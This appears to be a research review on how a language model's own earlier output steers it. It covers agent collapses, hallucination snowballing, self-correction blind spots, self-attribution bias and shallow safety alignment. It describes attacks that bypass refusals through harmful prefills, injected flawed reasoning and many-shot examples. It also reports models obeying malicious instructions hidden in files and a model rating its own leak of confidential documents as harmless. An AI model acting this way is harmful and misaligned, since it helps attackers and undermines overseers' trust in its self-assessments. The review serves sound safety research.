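An o3-mini run is a clearer case of copying. The model started to write that it was moving the simulation to the next day without calling the tool that does so. It made no working tool call for the last 1,300 or so messages of the run, and it sometimes wrote exactly the same sentence on consecutive turns. The harness answered each failure with the same reminder, so the context came to resemble the repeated text in Xu and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI trained o3-mini to think before answering, so if copying was the cause, thinking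 does not always keep a model from being steered by its earlier outputs, even though it did in the running sum.

Goal commitment better explains a run by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model acted as if a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, because it had checked its inventory only once, before the goods arrived. It emailed the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The emails followed a pattern, but they were also a way to get the money back, and someone who really had been cheated might well have sent several angry emails too.

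All of these models are now old. A second version of the benchmark lasts a full simulated year and has a variant in which several agents compete (*AutoVend*, 2026). *AutoVend* also notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A higher balance would show that newer agents run the business better, but not whether they are less affected by their own records.

### How common are such failures?

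Sinha and colleagues made a rough estimate from a public collection of failed agent runs, each with notes on what went wrong. The collection comes from *AgentDebug*, a paper by Zhu and colleagues that classifies agents' errors. The runs cover three benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions require research and tools; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world; and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

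Sinha and colleagues read these notes and looked for agents that had kept repeating earlier mistakes until the task failed. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 48 percent on ALFWorld and 33 percent on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

These percentages are shares of failed runs. If an agent failed a quarter of its ALFWorld tasks, a share of 48 percent would mean that the problem affected 12 percent of its tasks. Agents may also repeat themselves in successful runs, which the sample does not include.

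More importantly, the percentages are based on Sinha and colleagues' own manual reading, and nobody replaced the early mistakes with correct steps to test whether the agents would then have succeeded. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step in these tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement, and give this as a reason for preferring the running sum.

Their search was also broad. It covered plans that had become illogical because of earlier errors, cases in which an agent misjudged its progress, and cases in which it noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause. An agent that blames the wrong cause may then reason sensibly from its false belief, which is not what happened in the running sum.

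### Long contexts and lost information

Backlund and Petersson tested whether long contexts caused the collapses in Vending-Bench. The harness gave each model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so the context grew at first and then stayed the same length. If length were the cause, performance should decline while the context was growing. They compared the average day the context filled up with the average day sales stopped.

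| Model | Context full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing length can't be the whole explanation. But the correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that a full context causes collapse, because a model that sends fewer messages per simulated day tends to reach both points later. Better evidence for their conclusion is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context stopped growing, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku usually failed long before its context was full.

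This is evidence against length as the sole cause, but self-conditioning could still be a cause, because 30,000 tokens of history could record either failed orders or successful ones.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the context size for GPT-4o mini, which did worse with 30,000 or 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. If the agent had failed because it lost information, the larger contexts should have helped, since they preserved more. As with the sliding window in the running sum, either the old mistakes or the extra length could explain the result. The experiment used only one small model and five runs per setting, so it can't show which explanation is right.

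Lost information is a more plausible cause in the Pokémon game. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the harness, which replaced the agent's stored actions with a summary every 100 turns. If a summary omitted that a path was blocked, the agent might try the path again even if it wasn't copying its earlier actions. A false statement in a summary could cause similar problems, because the summary stayed in the context after the original actions were cleared.

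A model can also fail to use information that is still in its context. On MRCR, a test of long-context ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0 percent with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens but 16.4 percent at one million. An agent that can't find the record of a failed attempt may repeat it, much as it might if the record had been deleted. Showing that the repeated actions themselves caused further repetition would require a comparison with an equally long history of more varied actions, which the Pokémon runs lacked.

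Sometimes lost information and copying occur together. In one of the ALFWorld failures, the agent's early notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had found there. According to the annotation, this "set a precedent" for all its later notes. The agent lacked the information it needed to avoid repeating its search, partly because it kept writing the same kind of incomplete note. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which also classifies agent failures, has separate categories for loops and missing context, and this run seems to belong in both.

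### False beliefs and hard tasks

If a false belief keeps an agent stuck, learning the truth should free it. One Vending-Bench run came close to testing this. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245, then stopped giving useful replies. Hundreds of messages later, it began to write a story about itself in which a despairing agent checks its inbox. Around message 1,081, it noticed that an email about its delivery was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It then had the machine restocked and resumed selling.

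This suggests that the false belief about the delivery had kept the collapse going. But the model had seen the email before without drawing the right conclusion. It had also stopped writing its usual kind of reply shortly before it recovered, so breaking the pattern may have helped.

Task difficulty is harder to rule out, because an agent that can't find a good action is likely to try bad ones again. The WebShop agent that kept rewording its search may not have found anything else to try. One way to check would be to give a fresh agent the same situation and facts, without the record of failed attempts. If it also chose the failed action, the record would not be needed to explain the choice.

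In Vending-Bench, the same model with the same starting conditions did well in some runs and collapsed in others, so the task's difficulty can't fully explain the failures. Small differences early in a run, such as whether a delivery came before or after the agent tried to use it, may have had large effects. We would expect this variation if early mistakes lead to later ones, but it doesn't show whether they do so through copying or a false belief.

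An agent's incentives, and not only its history, may affect whether it falls into a loop. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini did not sell more. It appeared to get stuck waiting for the next day, which they attribute to the lack of financial pressure. The evidence is weak because they ran this version only five times and the results varied widely.

The o3-mini run would suit the edited-history method. An experimenter could stop it after a few hundred failed announcements, replace them with correctly formatted tool calls and matching results, and leave the date, stock and balance unchanged. A second run would continue from the same point with the failed announcements intact, plus a message explaining that no tool call had gone through. If only the edited run recovered, the likely cause would be that the model was copying its earlier announcements. If the explanation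 alone was enough, the model had probably been stuck because it did not realise that its calls were failing.

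## Wrong answers that a model goes on to defend

A false belief can keep an agent stuck, and it can also lead the agent to make new false claims in support of it, including some that the agent would reject if asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it snowballs when the model makes more false statements to justify it.

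### A wrong first word

When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorization 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

The models usually answered yes-or-no questions as people do, giving the answer first and then explaining it. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7 percent of GPT-4's answers and 98.4 percent of ChatGPT's. The model produces that token in a single run of its network, before it has written any working. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that one run is not enough to test a large number for primality, so the first word is often a guess. That guess stays in the context and affects what follows. After writing "No, 9677 is not prime", the model is likely to continue with a pair of factors, which must be false because 9677 is prime.

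Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 questions. One set asked about prime numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, for combinations where none had. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights and asked about a route that did not exist. A wrong answer led the model to name a factor, a senator or a flight, which Zhang and colleagues could check. GPT-4 was wrong 83 percent of the time and ChatGPT 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model, in a new session, about the false claims it had made.

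| Subject of the false claim | ChatGPT recognised it as false | GPT-4 recognised it as false |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |
| Prime numbers | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |

Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT recognised an average of 67 percent of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. ChatGPT's average should be nearer 66, since they give 98 of 153 as 68.6 percent when it is 64.1 percent. The conference version, published the next year (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), added LLaMA2-70B-chat, which recognised 94 percent of its false claims.

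If GPT-4 had not known whether 13 divides 9677, it should have done no better in a new session. The difference was that the context no longer contained the wrong answer. A lack of ability can still explain the first word, since the model had no chance to work the answer out, but it can't explain most of the false claims that followed.

A model that tends to say "no" would answer "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" correctly, and so seem to recognise its mistake even if it hadn't. This may explain the results with prime numbers, because GPT-4 had wrongly said "no" to the original questions too. With flights and senators, however, the models had to switch from "yes" to "no", and they usually did. A more serious problem is that the second question was also narrower and drew attention to a single claim. To measure the effect of the wrong answer alone, an experimenter would have to ask the narrow question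 twice, once with that answer in the context and once without it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to exposure bias. But a factorisation commonly follows "No" in answers about whether a number is prime, so ordinary pattern continuation explains the error at least as well. Goal commitment is less plausible, as nobody had given GPT-4 an objective that required 9677 to have factors. Its false arithmetic looks purposeful only because it supports what the model had already written. In a long agent run, an observer could easily mistake similar behaviour for the pursuit of a goal.

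### Working before answering

This form of snowballing is an early result, and its simplest cause is easy to remedy. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's average error rate fell to 4 percent and ChatGPT's to 9 percent, and both models got every senator question right. However, when GPT-4 was asked separately about the false claims in its remaining wrong answers, it recognised about 95 percent of them as false. Reasoning before answering made an early mistake less likely but did little to help the model recover from one.

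Reasoning models think before they answer, so they seldom have to guess at the first word, but they can still make a mistake in their thinking and build on it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the R1-Distill models, open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. When asked whether a passage of reasoning about some other question addressed the question at hand, the larger models almost always answered correctly that it did not. But when the same passage was placed at the start of their own thinking, they often continued from it. Across the kinds of passage tested, accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent of its original level.

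Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant opening. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the opening. In 29, it reconsidered at least once, but only rechecked a detail and kept solving the wrong problem. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from these short openings. This may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, as Sinha and colleagues suggested for the running sum.

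Irrelevant openings are an extreme test because a model would rarely start that way by itself. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer despite a more ordinary error inserted into their thinking. But a model can also use its thinking to defend a mistake. In one example from *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a user asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark, and the experimenters injected the concept of an antibiotic. The model wrote in its thinking that the user had corrected the request, and it wrote about antibiotics. Much less is known about leading closed models. Yang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users cannot access those models' thinking.

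### The same mistake in the user's message

None of this shows that it matters whose mistake it is. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares a model's response to a mistake in the user's message with its response to the same mistake in its own output. In a simple test, the user asks for the answer to 1 + 1, and "The answer is 3." appears either in the user's message or as a prefill in the model's output. In Tsui's example, the model politely corrects the user but ends its turn without comment when the mistake is in its own output.

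He measures the difference with what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's output})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A score of 0 means a model does equally well with both, and a score of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own output. Tsui tested 14 open models without thinking, and their average $B$ was 64.5 percent. The table shows how often they reached the right answer, including when he added the word "Wait" after the error in their output.

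| Type of question | Error in user's message | Error in model's output | Error in model's output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, so the models could have corrected most of these mistakes but didn't. Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected nearly every error in its own output, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B corrected almost none. Two closed models that allowed prefills, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 percent.

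Tsui warns against reading 64.5 percent as the share of their own mistakes that models miss in ordinary use, because he inserted the errors and the models were unlikely to have made many of them. He also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4 to 11 percent of cases. He treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, but even that may be too high, since a model sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without noticing an error in the first.

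These percentages are far below the 67 and 87 percent that Zhang and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Zhang and colleagues asked about one specific claim, such as whether 13 divides 9677. Tsui's models had to find the error in a whole solution and then solve a problem they had already failed to solve once.

### Training on polished answers

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. People who write example answers for a model usually submit a final version without the false starts. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in five datasets used to train models that don't reason before answering. The median example contained none, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning text. Reasoning text is also much longer, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

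To test the explanation, he trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Over 98 percent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. On school maths, its success rate with errors in its own output rose from 2 to 36 percent. Its success rate with errors in the user's message fell from 65 to 56 percent, which also narrowed the gap between the two and so accounts for part of the reduction in the blind spot.

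Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, because a model with a small blind spot can still leave many errors uncorrected. On the harder maths problems, one R1-Distill model reached the right answer 49 percent of the time wherever the error appeared, so its blind spot was close to zero even though it failed on about half of the problems. Yang and colleagues used a more demanding standard, comparing their models with the same models solving the problem from scratch.

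*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that models recover better from misleading early reasoning after they practise solving problems starting partway through a failed attempt.

### Continuing, trusting or not checking

A model that leaves a mistake in its output might be continuing a likely text, treating the text as reliable because it is its own, or not checking it. Tsui's main comparison, between errors in the model's output and errors in the user's message, can't separate these explanations. When the error is in the model's output, the answer already looks finished, so the likely next step is to end the turn. When it is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply, and a user who offers an answer seems to want it checked. Tsui therefore limits his claim to the model's role in the conversation and does not extend it to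 authorship. The tested models had not written the errors in either case, and those in the school maths problems were written by GPT-4.1.

To isolate failures to check, Tsui left the wrong text in place and added only the cue "Wait". The large improvement suggests that many of the models had not been checking. However, a correction is also the likely continuation of "Wait", so the improvement may not come entirely from checking. Every item contained an error, so the test does not show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer. A similar cue ("But wait, let me think again.") helped Yang and colleagues' reasoning models with incorrect reasoning, but accuracy still reached only about half of its normal level. Those models had often been checking already, but they had not checked the part that was wrong.

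Tsui also found that the network's internal activity differs depending on whether text is in the user's turn or the model's. He averaged this difference and subtracted it while Llama-3.1-8B was processing an error in its own output, to try to make the network treat the error as the user's. This raised the model's success rate on school maths from 2 percent to as much as 31 percent, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" hardly changed the network's activity in this respect, so it must work in some other way.

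A model's tendency to continue text in a likely way is easiest to isolate by putting another writer's words where its own output would go. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, incorrect reasoning from a weaker model that they did not test misled the models that continued it. The experiment shows that text can steer a model that did not write it, but not whether the model's own text would steer it more.

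That requires a comparison in which only the apparent author changes. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then to make a final choice. Before the final choice, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. In most cases it also received advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13 percent of the time when it could see the first one, compared with 32.5 percent when it could not. Seeing the answer should have made no difference, because it added no information about the city. When Kumaran and colleagues presented the visible answer as another model's, the effect disappeared, and Gemma changed its answer between 31 and 33 percent of the time whether or not the earlier answer was visible.

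On an easier task, where Gemma 3 had to say which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model corrected this 74.5 percent of the time but changed only 9 percent of its genuine answers, so it was not simply copying what it was shown. It also did not resist disagreement in general. When it was not shown its first answer and the other model disagreed, its confidence fell by more than twice as much as the advice justified.

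### Agents that judge their own actions

In agent tasks, the same kind of trust can affect safety checks. Developers sometimes ask an agent whether code it just wrote is correct or whether an action it took was risky. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers to such questions with the ratings it gave when the same code or action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, on programming and computer-use tasks.

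When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working piece above a randomly chosen failing one 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when it rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 89 percent when it did so in the same reply. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for failing code. In another test, models obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a file and wrote insecure code. They were up to five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as their own earlier output.

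Some of the shifts were extreme. In a simulated company, an agent leaked confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Khullar and colleagues also placed other models' code in the rating model's earlier turn, which let them separate authorship from position. The bias then often vanished, so position alone was not enough to produce it. A familiar style was not enough either, since the model gave its own code lower ratings when the code appeared in a user's message. The bias was strongest when the model's own code appeared in its own turn. Telling a model that it had written the code usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten, although Khullar and colleagues tried this only with code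 in the user's message. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 think more did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias sometimes extended beyond a model's own work. In 200 computer-use situations that the tested models had not produced, ratings still shifted when the action appeared in the model's turn. These tasks were also short, and Khullar and colleagues did not study agents with long histories. But their results suggest that edited-history experiments may understate how strongly an agent's real history affects it, because a model may trust inserted text less than its own.

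Khullar and colleagues suggest that developers move the action to a new conversation before asking for a judgement. Tsui similarly suggests passing one agent's output to another as input. This may remove the special trust a model places in its own output, but the second agent still has to check what it receives. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes a chain of four agents that turned financial figures into an edited report, with 346 false figures inserted at the first stage. GPT-4o detected 72 percent of them there, but only 51 percent at the last stage, after other agents had used the figures in calculations and written conclusions based on them.

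## How opening words and repeated examples weaken safety training

Once a model has begun a wrong answer, it often goes on to defend it. Similarly, a model that normally refuses harmful requests may comply if its context already contains the start of a harmful answer or many examples of harmful behaviour. This can happen because safety training strongly affects how an answer begins but may leave the model's tendency to continue its context largely intact.

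### A difference of a few tokens

The best-known evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared the base and aligned versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The base versions had only learned to predict text, while the aligned versions had also gone through post-training that taught them to refuse.

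Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions and obtained a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. Both versions then read these answers token by token. At every position, each version gives a probability for every possible next token, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

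Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If both versions give every token the same probability, $D_k$ is zero. If there were only two possible tokens, and the aligned model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76.

The aligned models' predictions diverged from those of their base models much more over the first few tokens than over the rest. Given a short opening of a harmful answer, the aligned models predicted the remainder much as their base models did.

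Nearly all refusals opened with the same few words. The aligned Llama model began 96.1 percent of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then made the base models begin their answers with a refusal. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 percent and the Gemma base model's from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

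The base models had not been trained to refuse. When an answer began with a refusal, they kept refusing because human writing usually continues that way. Pattern continuation can therefore keep a model safe as well as make it harmful, and a developer could get most of the measured benefit of safety training by changing only how answers begin.

A harmful opening also makes a harmful answer more likely. The aligned Llama model almost never answered these instructions harmfully, but it did so 42 percent of the time when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. With 40 tokens the rate was 57 percent, so the first five accounted for most of the increase.

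Probability theory allows for this. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by that of everything after it:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability. The second may stay close to 1, and once the first token is in place, it alone determines how likely the model is to complete the response.

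### Why the later tokens escape

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Tsui gives a similar reason for uncorrected mistakes, which is that example answers rarely contain false starts. Late refusals are rare in general, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* cites an analysis in which refusals usually began within the first 20 tokens of an answer.

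Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, so it reduces exposure bias only for the kinds of text the model is likely to produce during training. A model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so training has almost no occasion to penalise what would follow one.

Later work adds a mathematical reason. Training changes a model's weights according to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of each change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that these gradients are concentrated on the early tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theorem for base models that already tend to continue harmful text with more harmful text. Under its assumptions, two common post-training methods mainly change the model's predictions for early tokens and leave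 its later predictions close to the base model's. Further rounds of training don't remove the imbalance, because after each round the model still tends to continue harmful text in the same way.

### Training on recoveries

If models seldom see an answer turn from harm to refusal, developers can write examples that do. Qi and colleagues made 256 training examples, each from a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately, and otherwise it learned to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. These later refusals read oddly because they interrupt the answer mid-sentence, and people would be unlikely to write them unprompted. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, the researchers also included harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers.

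They applied this training to the aligned Llama model and again measured how often it continued harmfully.

| Length of harmful opening | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions, as one would expect if the training had reached deeper into the response. General usefulness fell slightly. In a standard comparison with an older model's answers, a judge preferred the Llama model's answers 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent.

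These results show that a model can predict text one token at a time and still abandon a harmful opening, but not that it had learned to recover in general, because every opening in the test was shorter than the longest ones in training.

Recovery training also helped a great deal with longer openings, but far less than it had helped the Llama model with short ones. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested 500-token openings, five times the length covered in training, on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had this kind of recovery training. It refused in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the set of instructions, while the version without recovery training refused in at most 1.3 percent.

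### Whether newer models recover

The models that Qi and colleagues compared are now old, and developers have had more than two years to act on the finding, but evidence from 2025 indicates that many had not solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models that normally refused nearly all harmful requests refused fewer than 10 percent after a harmful opening of 25 tokens. These models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens.

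The researchers counted a refusal only if a typical refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. A model that changed the subject or refused later would have counted as continuing. The openings also came from another model, which the researchers had deliberately trained to be harmful, and a model might react differently to harmful text of its own.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the newest closed model in these tests, and several generations have followed it. Since Claude 4.6 and its successors don't accept prefills, outsiders can't easily repeat the test on them. Blocking prefills removes one way for a harmful opening to get into an answer, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it wrote such an opening itself.

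Papers from 2026 still treat the problem as current. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes today's safety training as shallow, but it repeats that claim from Qi and colleagues. Two other papers add new evidence. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that four models still represented a request as harmful internally while they continued a harmful answer, and attributes the continuation to ordinary text prediction. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), the probability that a model would open with a refusal ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across five models before further training on harmful examples, and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. A defence applied during that training restored much of the lost probability.

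The models seem to recognise harm even when they fail to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through a harmful answer, many models refused. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity at this marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier was consistently less accurate at the last ordinary token of the answer.

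In principle, this helps agents, because their work consists of many short turns. Each turn opens with that marker, so the agent repeatedly passes through the point where refusal training is strongest. A harmful action in an earlier turn therefore differs from a harmful opening in the current answer. But models mostly learn to refuse requests from people, and an agent in the middle of a task is usually responding to a tool's output.

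### Flawed thinking and how to train against it

A misleading opening in a model's thinking can make its answers less safe as well as less accurate. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of thinking from the least safe of five R1-Distill models and had the other four continue from them. The share of safe answers to 313 harmful prompts fell in every model, including from 72 to 35 percent in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, a model from a different family, the share fell from 95 to 77 percent.

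By contrast, thinking from the safest R1-Distill model made the other R1-Distill models safer. Peng and colleagues report an average improvement of 91.7 percent, but most of this comes from the smallest model, whose safety rose from 14 to 51 percent. The 14-billion-parameter model gained less than two percentage points. Qwen3-4B became less safe even with this safer thinking, because it was already safer than the model that wrote it.

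Their remedy resembles that of Qi and colleagues but uses reinforcement learning. In part of the training, the model's thinking began with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning from another model, which favoured helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to abandon this reasoning to earn it. The training applied only to the tokens that the model wrote itself.

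When its reasoning started with a flawed opening, the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model gave safe answers 45 percent of the time before either kind of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 79 percent, while recovery training on the same data raised it to 99 percent. The test openings came from a different model than the training openings. The model with recovery training also refused fewer harmless requests than the one with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it had not just learned to refuse more.

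In a harder test, Peng and colleagues replaced all of the model's thinking with unsafe reasoning and let it write only the answer. It still answered safely 98 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with this training can evidently write an answer that contradicts all of its preceding reasoning.

The inserted reasoning had to be flawed for the training to help. When it was already safe, the model did worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. When every harmful request came with flawed reasoning, the model got no practice at starting well on its own, so it did worse than when only about half did.

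*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports similar progress without inserted openings, by training models in stages to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. This suppressed the tokens between the 20th and 100th of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that researchers know how to make models recover from short harmful openings, but that widely used models often lacked this ability. However, researchers tested all of these methods on single answers, while an agent's harmful record stretches over many turns.

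### Repeated examples as evidence

A record of many turns works more like a set of examples than like opening words. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of repeated examples of undesirable behaviour grows as a power law in the number of examples, up to hundreds of them. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* reports that harmless in-context learning follows the same kind of curve.

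Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, ask when such examples bring back behaviour that post-training has suppressed. They treat the model as if it were using Bayes' theorem to work out which of several patterns its context follows. Before any examples, each pattern has a prior probability. Every example then raises the probability of the patterns that made it likely and lowers that of the others. With two patterns, their law for the probability that the next example will be of the same kind is

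$$p(\text{next} \mid n \text{ examples}) = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $n$ is the number of examples in the context.
- $\rho^+$ is the prior probability of the pattern that the examples follow, and $\rho^-$ is that of the alternative.
- $P^+$ is the probability of such an example under the pattern it follows, and $P^-$ is its probability under the alternative.
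- $K$ is the efficiency of in-context learning, or how much each example counts.

The formula is a weighted average of $P^+$ and $P^-$. The weights depend on the odds that the context follows the first pattern, which after $n$ examples are

$$\text{odds}_n = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} \times r^n, \qquad r = \left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^K$$

where $r$ is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which each example multiplies the odds. If $r$ is more than 1, enough examples will overcome any prior above zero.

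Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful pattern has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and each example triples them. After six examples the odds are 729 to 1,000, and after seven they are 2,187 to 1,000, which is better than even. If safety training lowers the prior odds to 1 to 10,000, the harmful pattern passes even odds at the ninth example. If instead the prior odds stay at 1 to 1,000 but each example multiplies them by only 1.5, it passes them at the eighteenth. The table gives the probability of the harmful pattern in each case.

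| Prior odds | Ratio per example | No examples | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 20% | 69% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 3 | 0.01% | 2% | 18% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2% | 4% | 60% |

The change is sudden in the first two rows. A developer who tested either model with only a few examples might see almost no harm and conclude that the examples had no effect.

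### A lower prior or weaker updating

The middle row represents a model that finds the harmful pattern less plausible at first but learns from each example as readily as before. This only postpones the change. At a ratio of 3, a prior ten times lower delays the change by about two examples, however low the prior already was. A model starting at odds of 1 to a million would therefore still fail at the thirteenth example.

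In the last row, the model gives each example less weight. Reducing the ratio from 3 to 1.5 multiplies the number of examples needed by about 2.7 for any prior, and at a ratio of 1, examples would have no effect. Weaker updating is therefore the better protection over a long task, but a developer would want it only for harmful patterns, because an agent that ignored its context altogether would be of little use.

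A test without examples can't distinguish between these forms of protection. The first and last rows both start at 0.1 percent, but after nine examples they are at 95 and 4 percent. Both forms would also make a trained model need more examples than before, so an experimenter has to measure the whole curve to tell them apart.

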